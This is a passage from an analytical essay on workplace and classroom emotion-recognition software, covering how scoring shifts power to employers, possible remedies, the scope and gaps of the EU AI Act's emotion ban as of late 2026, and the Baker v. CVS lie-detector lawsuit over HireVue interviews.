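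These numbers are invented, and none of the studies above measured workers' faces before and after they learned about the scoring. But people do perform. The teacher described it from her own experience, South Korean jobseekers have paid for coaching in how to smile, and a student in Connecticut smiled widely through her HireVue interview. People will also perform for software that doesn't work, because they respond to what they believe it detects.

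How much this matters depends on what the institution wants to know. If a call centre wants agents to sound friendly, an agent who puts on a friendly voice is doing what it asked, though this puts some strain on the agent. Faking matters more when a score is meant to reveal stress, job satisfaction or a student's confusion, because the people it is most meant to identify have the strongest reason to hide their feelings. In the example, 30 workers still don't smile after their managers speak to them privately. Some of them may be unhappy, and others may have a facial palsy or be too tired to keep pretending.

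Developers could try to detect the acting. Roemmich and colleagues cite a large body of research on telling "fake" emotions from "genuine" ones. If such detection worked, a forced smile would no longer protect anyone, and a worker who wanted a good score would have to try to feel what the employer wanted, as the teacher had already begun to do.

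## How does emotion scoring shift power between institutions and the people they assess?

Power here means being able to set the terms for judging somebody and to enforce the judgement. A supervisor already has this power if an agent's bonus depends on whether the supervisor thinks the agent sounds sulky. Emotion analytics can add to it in five ways. The institution learns more about people than they learn about its criteria. It decides which feelings count as correct. It builds up a record that outweighs what people say about themselves, it puts people who refuse at a disadvantage, and it can pass responsibility to a supplier or a score. Inaccurate scores can increase an institution's power in all five ways, though in most of them accurate scores increase it more.

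### Judging by criteria that people can't see

Emotion scoring lets employers judge more of what workers do, and makes those judgments harder to challenge when workers don't know the standard. If a call-centre agent loses marks for not greeting a caller, she can play the recording and point to the greeting. If she loses marks for low empathy, and neither she nor her manager knows how the software calculates it, she has nothing to point to. The employer also gets data on pauses, pitch and expression that she gives off without meaning to.

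The French philosopher Michel Foucault found an older version of this in hospitals, schools and armies. In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault (1977) argues that kings displayed their power while ordinary people went unnoticed, but that institutions in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries increasingly kept out of sight while they examined the people under them. The Brothers of the Christian Schools, a French teaching order, wanted to examine its pupils every day, in spelling one day and arithmetic the next. The exams helped to train the pupils, but they also gave the teacher knowledge of each pupil that only the teacher was meant to have.

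Foucault's *Panopticism* (2008), a reprinted chapter of the same book, discusses Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison called the Panopticon. A guard in a central tower can see into every cell, but blinds and partitions stop the prisoners from seeing whether anyone is in the tower. Because they might be watched at any moment, they begin to police themselves, and the guard hardly needs to be there. Students at Nanjing University are in a similar position, since they can see the cameras but can't check whether face recognition is switched on.

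The comparison with the panopticon is imperfect. Its prisoners police themselves only because they know about the tower, so software that secretly scores old recordings gives an employer knowledge without changing how anyone behaves. Prisoners also know the rules, whereas workers who know that software scores their attitude, but not how, have to guess what counts. Their safest option is to hide anything that might look negative, which is roughly what the online teacher interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues ended up doing.

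### Deciding which feelings are correct

An employer can act on a score only if one end of the scale counts as good and the other as bad. Software can measure that a voice is flat, but somebody has to decide that flat is bad. Whoever sets the scale is in effect making a rule about feelings, because people whose pay depends on the score will try to show, or even to feel, whatever scores well.

The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild described such rules long before software could enforce them. She studied flight attendants and bill collectors for *The Managed Heart* (2012, first published in 1983). At a Delta Airlines training centre, she heard a pilot tell new flight attendants that their smile was their "biggest asset". She developed the concept of emotional labour and defined it partly by its purpose, which is to produce the right state of mind in other people.

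Hochschild compares the flight attendant with a boy in a nineteenth-century wallpaper factory. The factory owner claimed control over the boy's arm movements, and the airline claims control over the attendant's movements and her "emotional actions". The factory could count rolls of wallpaper, but an airline can't measure its service by counting smiles, because passengers notice forced ones and part of the job is to hide the effort. In 1980, one way to check was a published airline guide whose inspectors were deliberately demanding and noted whether the crew stayed cheerful.

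Emotion analytics lets employers score an agent's warmth on every call, whereas the airlines Hochschild studied had no such measure and could check only the occasional flight. Her account also suggests why the scores may disappoint employers: if customers value warmth that seems unforced, an agent who concentrates on scoring well for warmth could give worse service.

Rules about emotion often reach people as measurements. Stark and Hoey (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argue that models of emotion prescribe as well as describe, because people adjust their attitudes to fit a measure that looks objective. One technique they discuss, Bayesian Affect Control Theory, explicitly uses a culture's norms to predict which emotions are appropriate in typical situations, so that a virtual assistant can respond suitably. An interview score also contains a norm, but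 the recruiter is shown only the number.

Foucault's examples show how ranking people against a norm can by itself discipline them. A French military school sorted its pupils into classes by conduct and gave each class a different epaulette, from silver for the "very good" to brown wool for the "bad". For a time it also had a "shameful" class, which wore sackcloth. The rank itself rewarded or punished pupils, and it pressed them all towards the same model. The lecturers in Henan face similar pressure when their low heads-up rates appear in a staff group chat, although the rates don't affect their awards.

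A norm can suit some people much better than others. In the essay *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025), Nazanin Andalibi describes talking to 14 American job seekers who had been through emotion-scored interviews. Some worried that the systems had built-in expectations, such as that women smile more. The Decoder reports that the American Civil Liberties Union has filed a complaint alleging that HireVue and its client Intuit denied a deaf employee a promotion and that the rejection email advised her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims.

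### Believing the record over the person

Suppose an applicant says she was calm during an interview, but her file lists her as anxious. Whether a recruiter believes her depends partly on the recruiter's theory of emotion. Stark and Hoey explain that Basic Emotion Theory, which underlies much of the software on sale, treats expressions as true signs of inner states and as hard to hide from an expert. A recruiter who accepts this has little reason to believe her denial and may even take it as evidence that she is hiding something. Alan Fridlund's rival theory treats expressions as social displays that give no evidence of what somebody feels. Under that theory, the recruiter can't use the file to contradict her, because it describes only how she came across.

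Most of the patent applications that Boyd and Andalibi studied treat the system's reading of a person's emotions as more reliable than the person's own account. One claims to use haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, to reveal the "more than 90%" of emotions that never show on the face. Only six of the 86 applications included a measure of confidence or reported results as probabilities, so most of the proposed systems would not show a manager when to doubt a result. One application instead proposed having people label the emotions in their own writing, because the author "may be the only individual who truly knows".

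Foucault argues that written records turn a person into a "case", somebody to describe, measure, compare with others and correct. Having one's life written down was once a privilege of the powerful, but it became a way of controlling patients, prisoners and schoolchildren.

A complete archive also lets the institution choose its evidence. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 calls a year, and the calls' scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, 13 or 14 calls will fall below 50 through ordinary variation. A supervisor who listens to five random calls a month has about an 8 per cent chance of hearing any of them during the year. With software, the supervisor can sort the calls by score and find them all in a minute, with recordings attached. A manager who wants to get rid of the agent could use them to build a file that gives a false picture of the agent's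 work, even though every piece of evidence in it is accurate.

### Making refusal expensive

Consent is meaningful only if people who refuse are about as well off as people who agree. Applicants, workers and students need something that the institution controls, and the institution usually knows who has refused. Some of the patent applications let workers correct an inferred emotion or change the settings. Boyd and Andalibi point out that a supervisor can tell staff not to use these controls, and that workers may avoid them for fear of seeming to have something to hide.

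That fear can be rational even when refusing carries no official penalty. Imagine 100 applicants with calmness scores from 1 to 100, who know their own scores and can choose whether to share them. If nobody shares, an employer will treat each of them as average, about 50. Everyone above 50 then gains by sharing. Once they do, the employer can assume the rest average about 25, so everyone above 25 gains by sharing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until almost everyone is better off sharing.

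The example assumes that sharing a score has no downside in itself and that employers take silence as a sign of a low score. Unravelling also depends on employers trusting the scores, so more accurate scoring would make it harder for people to refuse to share them.

People are safer refusing monitoring as a group than alone. Meta says it scaled back a plan to collect employees' keystrokes and mouse movements after staff complained in 2026, according to The Irish Times. Meta's employees probably have more bargaining power than call-centre agents. Job applicants can hardly refuse as a group because they rarely know one another.

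### Passing on responsibility

Responsibility for a scored decision is split between the supplier that builds the model, the employer that sets the pass mark and the manager who acts on the result. If a call-centre agent loses a bonus, the manager can say that the software produced the score, the employer can say that the supplier designed the software, and the supplier can say that it only provides a tool. All three statements may be true, but they leave the agent with nobody to dispute the decision with.

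Some inventors present the absence of a human judge as an advantage. Boyd and Andalibi quote a patent application for a system to detect criminal intent that "eliminates the need for human intervention in determining intent of the subject". They also cite the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa, who calls such systems a workplace "black box" in which employees have to hand over personal information, while the employer avoids explaining its assessments because a computer made them. Foucault saw something similar in the Panopticon, which works the same way whoever is in the tower and whatever their motives.

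Using a supplier can occasionally make it easier to hold somebody responsible, because a regulator can investigate one company that scores applicants for a hundred employers but not every recruiter who dislikes an accent. That helps only if the law holds the supplier responsible, and it doesn't excuse the employer for choosing to judge people on their emotions.

### Who sees a score, and what happens next

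Designers settle some of these questions before any employer buys a product. Of the 86 patent applications, 36 described a chart or report, 24 described recommendations to the worker being observed, and 19 described employers using the output in performance evaluations. Eight described systems that could trigger security procedures, and two described systems that could contact the authorities. In total, 23 described actions that could directly affect someone's employment. In eight applications, a performance evaluation could rest on a single source, such as facial expressions or recorded phone calls.

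The same emotion estimate can help or harm a worker depending on what the system does with it. If software detects that an agent has just calmed a furious caller, it could suggest a break. Some of the applications would instead record which agents are good with angry callers and send them more. Boyd and Andalibi warn that this could burn out the people who are best at the job. Another design monitors a factory floor for anger and plays calming music or videos. If it kept misreading one Black worker as angry, it would keep interrupting him in front of his colleagues, which might eventually make him angry.

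Designers also decide whose judgement the model learns from. In one application, the "system owner", probably the worker's manager, labels which past conversations were problems, and the model learns to flag similar ones. The training data never includes the worker's view of those conversations. Several designs detect only anger, conflict or other negative states, while none detects only good work. An agent who shares a caller's frustration could lose marks for good service.

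Patent applications show what inventors thought would be useful, which may differ from what employers do. The table compares four systems that institutions have used.

| System | Who saw the results | Who set the criteria | What could follow | Who could overturn them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue interviews, 2019 | Recruiters, but not applicants | HireVue, using data on the employer's existing staff | A place in the high, medium or low tier | The employer, which could still pursue low-tier applicants |
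| Cogito at MetLife, 2019 | Agents saw prompts; supervisors saw a dashboard and totals | Cogito supplied the model | Coaching; managers said the data did not count towards reviews | Agents could ignore a prompt, but had no reported way to correct the totals |
| Cameras at Hangzhou No. 11 school, 2018 | Teachers | Not public; Hikvision supplied the system | A teacher's attention to the pupil, and supervision of teachers | No reported procedure |
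| Proctorio at the VU in Amsterdam, during the pandemic | University staff | Proctorio, with some settings for instructors | A review of the recording and possibly an accusation of cheating | The university; a student could also complain to a human rights institute, whose rulings are not binding |

Only MetLife's agents got information while they could still use it. The people assessed could not change a result themselves in any of the four cases, and where there was a known way to set a result aside, the institution that had bought the system decided whether to do so. An institution that has already paid for the software may not want to hear that it doesn't work, though it can still judge its purchase fairly.

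### Would better accuracy solve the problem?

A device that read feelings perfectly would end some serious wrongs. Nobody would lose a job over anger they didn't feel, and Black applicants would no longer need to smile more than white applicants to get the same score. Anyone falsely accused because of a score would be right to care more about ending these wrongs than about theories of power.

But the device would also give the employer more knowledge of its staff than any current product can. Boyd and Andalibi describe a worker who is annoyed with her supervisor, hides it and does her job well. Hiding it does no harm and keeps the relationship civil. If a device reveals her annoyance, the supervisor has to deal with a feeling that neither of them may be able to change. The device could also pick up signs of depression or a bereavement that she had every right to keep to herself. Corvite and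 colleagues likewise argue that some harms would remain even if suppliers fixed the accuracy and bias problems.

Three other remedies are disclosure of the criteria and scores, human review, and joint control. Under joint control, the people assessed would share in deciding, usually through a union or student body, whether to use a system, what it scores, who sees the results, and what consequences they may have.

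| Mechanism | Perfect accuracy | Disclosure | Human review | Joint control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institution knows more than the person | Makes it worse | Helps a lot with secret criteria, but the institution still knows as much | Little effect | Can limit what the institution collects |
| The institution decides which feelings are correct | No cure; makes the rule easier to enforce | Shows people the rule | Can allow exceptions | Gives people a say in the rule |
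| The record outweighs the person's word | Removes false records and strengthens true ones | Lets the person reply | Helps if the reviewer listens to the person | Can ban some uses of the record |
| Refusal is costly | Makes it worse | No cure | Little effect | Can allow a group to refuse together |
| Responsibility moves to a supplier or score | Little effect | Shows who chose what | Helps if the reviewer must give reasons | Names who agreed to the system |

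Human reviewers can make exceptions to a rule about feelings, but they can't change it. A reviewer can find that an agent wasn't hostile on a particular call, for example, but has no authority to decide that agents may sometimes sound fed up. Review also restores responsibility only if reviewers have to justify the decision in their own words. They need to give a reason the agent can dispute, such as "she interrupted the customer four times", instead of just reporting that the software gave her 43.

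Joint control is the only remedy in the table that does something about every mechanism, but a union might accept a scoring system that suits most of its members and penalises a few autistic ones. To guard against this, it would need to see results for different groups before agreeing. Joint control is also hardest to arrange in hiring, because applicants have no shared organisation and often don't yet work for the employer. Limiting what employers may score would probably help applicants more than joint control would.

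A more modest version of shared control is for employers to involve workers in decisions. Jeffrey Stanton, a professor of information studies at Syracuse University, thinks this makes workers less likely to object, the Irish Times reports. He also thinks cameras that track expressions could be useful, as long as employers don't use them for "negative feedback". That would be hard to guarantee, because praising the most cheerful half of a team also shows everyone who is in the other half.

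Stark and Hoey doubt that any safeguards are enough. If the science can't support suppliers' claims about a product, they argue, the product may be fatally flawed however carefully people use it. Roemmich and colleagues recommend considering refusal from the start, since neither technical fixes nor policy can remove many of the harms they found. Their position is persuasive for software that is supposed to show recruiters what applicants feel, but less so for a tool that privately alerts an agent when she is talking too fast, because she can check that herself and nobody else acts on it.

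### Where scoring could help the people assessed

Human supervisors judged people's moods long before software did, and often unfairly. A recruiter's hunch, like a software score, is secret, follows a norm and is hard to appeal against. Software extends this power because it can apply one judgement to every call and keep the results for years. A supervisor notices only a few moments, forgets them over time, and may have colleagues who disagree.

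Consistent records could protect workers from a hostile supervisor. Suppose a manager calls an agent "abrasive", but her last 1,000 calls average 81 for courtesy and the team averages 80. She has a strong defence, but only if she can get both figures. An employer that shows agents only their own scores prevents them from comparing, much as the side walls in the Panopticon keep prisoners from communicating. A fair rule would let employees use any data that the employer can use against them, including the team's results with the names removed.

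Accurate tools might also direct help to people who need it. Trust for London's *Data on our minds*, a summary of research on affective computing at work, gives the example of measuring fatigue to reduce workplace accidents. This is a good case for monitoring because fatigue is a bodily state, a tired lorry driver can kill people, and the remedy is to stop and rest. The employer doesn't need to keep the reading for an annual review, and drivers who expect it to count against them have a reason to cover the sensor.

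Helping with stress is harder because the employer may be causing it. Andalibi argues that emotion analytics doesn't address the deeper problems behind workers' poor wellbeing. If a call centre has too few staff, scoring each agent's stress may lead to advice about breathing exercises instead of more hiring. An average for a whole department could show managers that Mondays are especially stressful without identifying anyone, but an average for a team of three would give individuals little privacy. Some promised benefits don't require scoring. The only thing the job seekers in Andalibi's essay appreciated was being able to interview remotely at a time that suited them.

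The most promising use may be to collect evidence of abuse by customers. One customer service representative in Roemmich's study had to stay upbeat with openly racist callers while software prompted her to smile more. A system built for her benefit would have monitored the callers. It could detect shouting and slurs and save the recording if she pressed a button, and the company could give her the right to end the call and take a paid break. The system wouldn't need to estimate anyone's emotions, since a slur is abuse whatever the caller feels. Not estimating emotions would also avoid much of the trouble Budapest Bank got into, provided the company told callers about the monitoring.

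Records like these could support a claim for higher pay. Boyd and Andalibi compare them with the logs that low-paid workers have kept to prove that employers owed them wages. An agent who could show that she takes three times as many abusive calls as her colleagues would have a good argument for a bonus. But Boyd and Andalibi warn that an employer may treat putting up with customers as part of the job and use the records only to check that she does it cheerfully. Hochschild also thought that emotional labour could be a good thing, and that how much it harms workers depends on how a system distributes money, status and wellbeing. The agent and her employer would therefore need to agree, before the software is switched on, who owns the recordings and how much an abusive call adds to her pay.

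## What does the European ban cover, and what does it leave out?

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, unless its purpose is medical or concerns safety. The ban has no exception for consent. One worker in Roemmich's study said his American employer got staff to sign a form so that it could keep an emotion-tracking camera, but a European call centre could not do this.

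The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the Act did not contain this ban. The European Parliament put it forward in June 2023, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The EU's data protection bodies had wanted a wider ban. In a joint opinion, they called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and recommended a general ban with exceptions for purposes such as health and research, according to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a March 2026 analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

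Lawmakers gave two reasons for the ban in Recital 44, one of the Act's explanatory notes. The first is weak science. They criticised emotion software for limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues used in their review of facial expressions. The second is unequal power, because workers and students are in a poor position to object to such intrusive software. This imbalance explains why the ban covers only work and education. Weak science alone would be just as good a reason to stop a shop from using the same software on its customers, which the Act allows.

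### The ban element by element

The ban applies only when four conditions are all met. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published on 4 February 2025, gives the fullest account of them. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say.

The first condition is that somebody places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it, so the ban applies to the supplier as well as to the employer or school. Bundesnetzagentur explains that "use" covers any time after a system's release, so an employer that bought emotion tracking in 2022 had to switch it off in 2025.

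For the ban to apply, the system must also infer emotions. The Commission reads "emotions" broadly to include attitudes, so a supplier can't avoid the ban by reporting that a call-centre agent has "an angry attitude" rather than that she is angry. Pain and fatigue don't count, because the Act treats them as physical states.

The article does not mention biometric data. The Commission limits the ban to inferences from such data, based on the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, to keep the ban consistent with the Act's other rules on these systems. This data includes faces, voices, gait, heartbeats and typing rhythm. The ban stops an employer from inferring that an agent is frustrated from her typing rhythm, but not from the words she types.

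The third condition is that the system is used in a workplace or in education. A workplace can be an office, a shop, a car or a virtual space, and the ban protects applicants, trainees, volunteers and self-employed people as well as employees. Education includes vocational and online courses, and the ban also protects people applying for a place. It doesn't apply to a language-learning app that reads emotions if somebody uses the app privately, but it does if a university requires students to use it.

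Finally, the ban doesn't apply to systems used for medical or safety reasons, an exception the Commission interprets narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't qualify. An employer may measure stress or concentration where a lapse would be dangerous, such as around heavy machinery, but only if no less intrusive method would work. It may not use the results to judge performance. Monitoring office workers for stress, burnout or depression remains illegal, even if the employer wants to help them.

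The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Scott, 2026, *EU AI Act Shock*). The percentage is the higher figure for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the *lower* of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €350,000.

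### Smiles, applicants and customers

Under the guidelines, software infers an emotion when it labels somebody as happy because of a smile, but not when it only detects the smile. A television broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile at the camera, but a shop may not use software to infer from a missing smile that an assistant is unhappy or angry with customers.

This distinction follows the science but does much less to limit institutions' power. An employer whose software only counted smiles could argue that it may still prompt agents to smile more, as one worker in Roemmich's study was prompted to do, and even base a bonus on the count. According to Wolters Kluwer, EPIC has raised the concern that suppliers could use this distinction to avoid the ban.

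Under the guidelines, the ban applies again once a system uses the smile to infer an emotion. But a manager may see a low smile count and conclude that an agent is sulking. It is unclear whether the ban would apply then, because the Act bans AI systems that infer emotions, and here the manager makes the inference.

Employers may not use emotion recognition in recruitment or during a probationary period. HireVue's 2019 interviews would probably have broken this rule, at least where the software used the face to estimate how excited applicants seemed about a task. Its current models score only words, so on the Commission's reading they fall outside the ban. The hard case would be a model that went straight from facial movements to a "hireability" score without labelling an emotion. The applicant would still lose points for her face, but the supplier could argue that the system had inferred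 neither an emotion nor an attitude.

In call centres, the guidelines let employers track callers' anger or impatience, for example to help agents cope, but not the agents' own emotions. The company therefore has to separate the two voices on each call, which is fairly easy if the phone system records each speaker on a separate channel and harder if it makes a single mixed recording. For cameras in shops and banks, the guidelines require that no employees be tracked and that there be "sufficient safeguards". The Future of Privacy Forum considers this a superficial treatment of the problem.

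Even if call-centre software completely separates callers from agents and infers only the callers' emotions, managers may still use the results to score agents. The ban does not clearly apply in that case, although an agent's pay may depend on the score.

### The rule applied to four systems

| System | Under the guidelines | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam that tracks call-centre agents' emotions | Banned | Using it only for the agent's own training, with no effect on the job |
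| Sentiment scores from call transcripts | Outside the ban | Adding pitch, loudness or other features of the voice |
| Fatigue alarm for drivers | Outside the ban | Also inferring anger or stress, unless the safety exception applies |
| Gaze flags in an online exam | Outside the ban | Also inferring anxiety or interest |

The webcam is the clearest case, since the European Commission uses it as an example of a banned system. The Commission's guidelines do allow emotion recognition for an agent's personal training, if the results don't reach human resources and can't affect the agent's assessment or promotion. This would permit something like Rosalind Picard's proposal to show agents their data before their supervisors see it, but not a dashboard that shows supervisors their agents' emotions. The article itself, though, makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so a court could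 decide that the Commission had no basis for adding a third exception.

The guidelines' closest example to a call transcript is software that analyses the tone of a written article. A transcript is a less obvious case, because speech recognition has to process a recording of the agent's voice to produce it. Still, the words themselves are probably not biometric data, and Scott also treats text-only sentiment analysis as lawful. The position changes if a model takes in the audio directly, since it may use tone of voice as well as words. A buyer therefore needs to know what goes into the model, and can't rely on a product name like "conversation analytics".

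A fatigue alarm needs no exception, because fatigue isn't an emotion under the Act. Stress is harder to place, because the Act doesn't classify it and it can affect some of the same bodily signals as fatigue. Wolters Kluwer infers that the Commission regards stress as an emotion, since the guidelines rule out general stress monitoring at work. A stress alarm for a crane operator could still qualify under the safety exception.

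The guidelines forbid employers to reuse data collected under the safety exception, but this rule doesn't cover fatigue alarms, which fall outside the ban and so don't need the exception. If a haulage company used a year of fatigue alarms to decide which drivers to dismiss, the drivers would have to rely on data protection or employment law to challenge the decision.

The guidelines permit gaze tracking in exams as long as it only follows where students look, for instance to detect forbidden notes. If the software also infers anxiety, the ban applies. The guidelines also treat inferring students' interest and attention as banned, though the Act does not list attention as an emotion. Software may therefore use head and eye movements to detect that a student is looking at notes, but not to infer that the student is bored. A European university that copied Nanjing's heads-up rate could argue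 that it was only counting raised heads, but the argument would fail if the system reported the count as attention.

The article mentions only emotions, but the Commission reads it as covering intentions too, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes both. Proctoring software that ranks students by how likely they are to be cheating arguably infers an intention from their eye and head movements. Yet in its guidelines the Commission approves gaze tracking on the ground that it infers no emotion, without considering intention. A student challenging such a ranking could cite the Commission's broad reading of the article to dispute its approval of gaze tracking.

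### Where things stand in late 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July. The amendments kept the emotion ban and added bans on AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The amendments matter more for systems that the ban does not cover. The Act classes many uses of AI in employment and education as high-risk, along with emotion recognition outside the banned settings. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as review by people with the training and authority to do it properly. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system discussed here. The ban does not cover scoring agents' transcripts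 for sentiment, and until December 2027 employers that do this will not have to meet most of the requirements for software that evaluates workers.

One duty did take effect on the original date, 2 August 2026. Companies that use emotion recognition on customers must now tell them. Budapest Bank had once said that doing this at the start of a call would take too long. Enforcement may lag behind, since Denmark had still not named a national supervisor for the newly applicable rules on 6 August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

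Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) supervises the emotion ban and lists it among its responsibilities in its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. Scott reports that the Workplace Relations Commission enforces the workplace ban in Ireland and that the data protection authority, the CNIL, enforces it in France. A digital agency, an employment body and a privacy regulator may well approach the same dashboard differently, at least until the Court of Justice rules on a case.

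No fine or court ruling under the emotion ban appears to have become public by early December 2026. The closest thing to enforcement is in Denmark, where Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in September that it had completed its first inspections of banned AI practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The inspections included the telemarketing industry, so they may have targeted emotion tracking of sales agents. But the agency also enforces the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, which are just as relevant to telemarketing.

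In April 2026, Scott wrote that a "stunning number" of call-centre and communications suppliers were still selling banned functions in Europe. Scott names none of them and gives no evidence for the number, so the article can't establish how common such sales are. Scott also writes that a handful of suppliers, also unnamed, have quietly removed emotion features from their European products.

MorphCast is back on sale in the EU and leaves compliance to its customers. Selling it there may be legal, since emotion recognition is allowed in many settings. But its suggested uses have included job interviews and online classes, both of which can fall under the ban. The ban binds suppliers as well as customers, so a regulator may eventually have to decide whether a clause in the terms of use protects a supplier that suggests such uses.

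### Is the ban too narrow?

On 31 October 2024, three months before the ban took effect, the Dutch data protection authority asked for views on how to interpret it. EPIC (2024) replied on 17 December, urging the authority to define emotion recognition broadly and to either allow no exceptions or interpret the medical and safety exception narrowly. It argued that the systems violate people's rights and that no scientific evidence shows they work.

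EPIC has a good point that the weak science is a reason to doubt the exception for safety uses too, since a system that can't recognise panic won't make a crane any safer. But EPIC slightly overstates its claim about the evidence, because the software in Marx and colleagues' study did detect some positive feeling.

The authority has since interpreted the ban fairly broadly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that interpretation covers identifying emotions as well as inferring them, includes intentions, and applies the ban to home working, distance learning and recruitment.

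The Future of Privacy Forum finds the ban's scope uncertain in several places. The ban may not cover intentions. If software predicted from an employee's face in video meetings that she was about to resign, a court that followed the article's wording could decide that the ban did not apply. It is also unclear whether the ban covers moods, which the Act does not distinguish from emotions. The forum also asks what happens when emotion detection is only a secondary function, as in a meeting transcription tool that also rates how people feel. The guidelines are fairly clear for employers and schools, since permitted exam software becomes illegal if they also use it to detect emotions, but less clear for a supplier whose main product is lawful.

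The most serious uncertainty concerns the definition of biometric data. Under the GDPR, such data must allow or confirm the identification of a particular person. The AI Act's definition has no such requirement, and the Commission applies that broader definition to the ban. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that, under Recital 14 of the Act, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court followed the recital strictly, the ban might not cover a classroom camera that scored expressions but couldn't tell one pupil from another, even though the teacher could see which pupil had triggered it.

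The ban's omission of text has larger practical effects than any of these, because HireVue and many call-centre suppliers have been moving towards analysing words anyway. Union representatives in Britain described to Pannini and Benassi how agents' variable pay was tied to sentiment scores. An EU employer could do the same without breaking the emotion ban, provided the scores came only from transcripts.

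Treating text differently has a scientific justification, because a plain statement of anger is better evidence of anger than a frown. But the law's other reason for the ban was unequal power, which more accurate readings don't correct. A ban on all emotion inference from text would also cover harmless tools, such as a filter that moves angry customer emails to the top of the queue. A better rule would forbid employers to use emotion scores from any source to decide on hiring, pay or discipline.

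The EU's directive on platform work, which applies from December 2026, gives platform workers broader protection. It forbids companies such as delivery apps to use automated systems to process any data about workers' emotional or psychological state, not just biometric data. It therefore protects couriers' messages from automated emotion analysis, which the ban does not do for call-centre agents' transcripts.

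The power argument also applies beyond work and education. A person claiming asylum depends on the official interviewing them at least as much as a job applicant depends on a recruiter. Yet the Act treats emotion recognition in migration and policing as high-risk instead of banning it. The Act allows member states and collective agreements to give workers stronger protection, but that provision covers only employment.

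### Does it block useful support?

The opposite criticism is that the ban stops employers from helping people. *Emotion AI will not fix workplace* cites an analysis of 229 suppliers and 86 patent applications in which the companies and inventors promised fairer hiring, better performance and improved wellbeing. Under the guidelines, an employer may not use a system that detects burnout from voices or monitors the emotional tone of video meetings to prevent conflict, even if the whole team wants it.

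This is a loss for some people, such as the respondent in Corvite's study who hoped for early warning of a relapse. Wolters Kluwer expects the ban to discourage development of such tools for offices, but considers wellness monitoring there closely tied to tracking productivity. An employee can't easily know which purpose her employer has in mind, and that purpose may change after a bad quarter.

The ban still allows employers and schools to use emotion recognition to assist autistic people, or to make work and lessons more accessible to people who are blind or deaf. For example, software could describe a colleague's facial expression to a blind employee during a meeting. The guidelines' treatment of the language app also suggests that a worker could choose her own mood-tracking app, as long as her employer didn't require it or receive the results.

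On current evidence, workers lose little from the ban, because commercial products have been poor at detecting the negative feelings an employer would need to know about to offer support. That could change if somebody developed a reliable test for burnout. A doctor could then use it on a worker who came for help, since the guidelines place medical examinations outside the ban, and the worker's employer would not need to see the result.

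## How can people challenge a score where there is no ban?

In most of the world, employers may still score people's emotions, and even in the EU they may score call transcripts for sentiment. Anyone who objects usually has to rely on a law written for another purpose. In the United States, applicants have sued under laws on lie detectors and biometric data, and a civil liberties group has filed a discrimination complaint. None of these cases has led to a ruling on whether a score was right. British workers depend mainly on data protection law.

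### An interview as a lie detector test

Brendan Baker, from Massachusetts, applied for a supply chain job at the pharmacy chain CVS around January 2021. He recorded a HireVue interview and didn't get the job. In *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* (2023), he argued that the interview was a lie detector test, which Massachusetts forbids employers to give to applicants.

The state defines such a test broadly, as a device or written examination used to detect deception, verify truthfulness or give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty of an individual". The law also covers tests that are only claimed to do these things, so Baker didn't have to show that the software could spot a liar, and it wouldn't help a company to admit that its product doesn't work.

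Much of Baker's evidence came from HireVue's publications. The company said in one blog post that video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection, screen out embellishers", and in another it included "an innate sense of integrity and honor" in its description of conscientiousness. A HireVue patent listed honesty among the qualities an interview might cover. Baker also alleged that HireVue sent recordings to Affectiva, whose software scored them for anger, fear, joy, contempt and smirks, among other things. He said CVS gave applicants no way to opt out or meaningfully challenge the result.

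The Affectiva allegation is the weakest part of Baker's case. One of his sources for it was slides from a 2016 developer event, and HireVue had stopped building facial analysis into new assessments about a year before his interview. CVS may have been using an older model that still scored faces, but nobody has established this in court. Baker's argument about honesty didn't depend on the allegation, because the Massachusetts law also covers written tests.

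His second claim was simpler. Massachusetts requires every job application form to carry a notice that lie detector tests are illegal, whether or not the employer uses them, and CVS's form had no such notice. Applicants can claim at least $500 per violation.

CVS asked the court to dismiss only the notice claim. It argued that applicants had no right to sue over a missing notice, and that the omission had not harmed Baker. Judge Patti Saris rejected both arguments in *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* on 16 February 2024. The notice requirement is in a subsection of the law, and anyone "aggrieved" by a violation of that subsection can sue. Saris accepted that the notice would not have told Baker that a HireVue interview was a lie detector test, but she reasoned that it would have made him view the interview more critically. She added that applicants who never took a HireVue interview might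 not be able to show the same harm.

Saris did not decide whether a HireVue interview is a lie detector test, because CVS had not contested the main claim at that stage. She also had to assume that Baker's account of the software was true.

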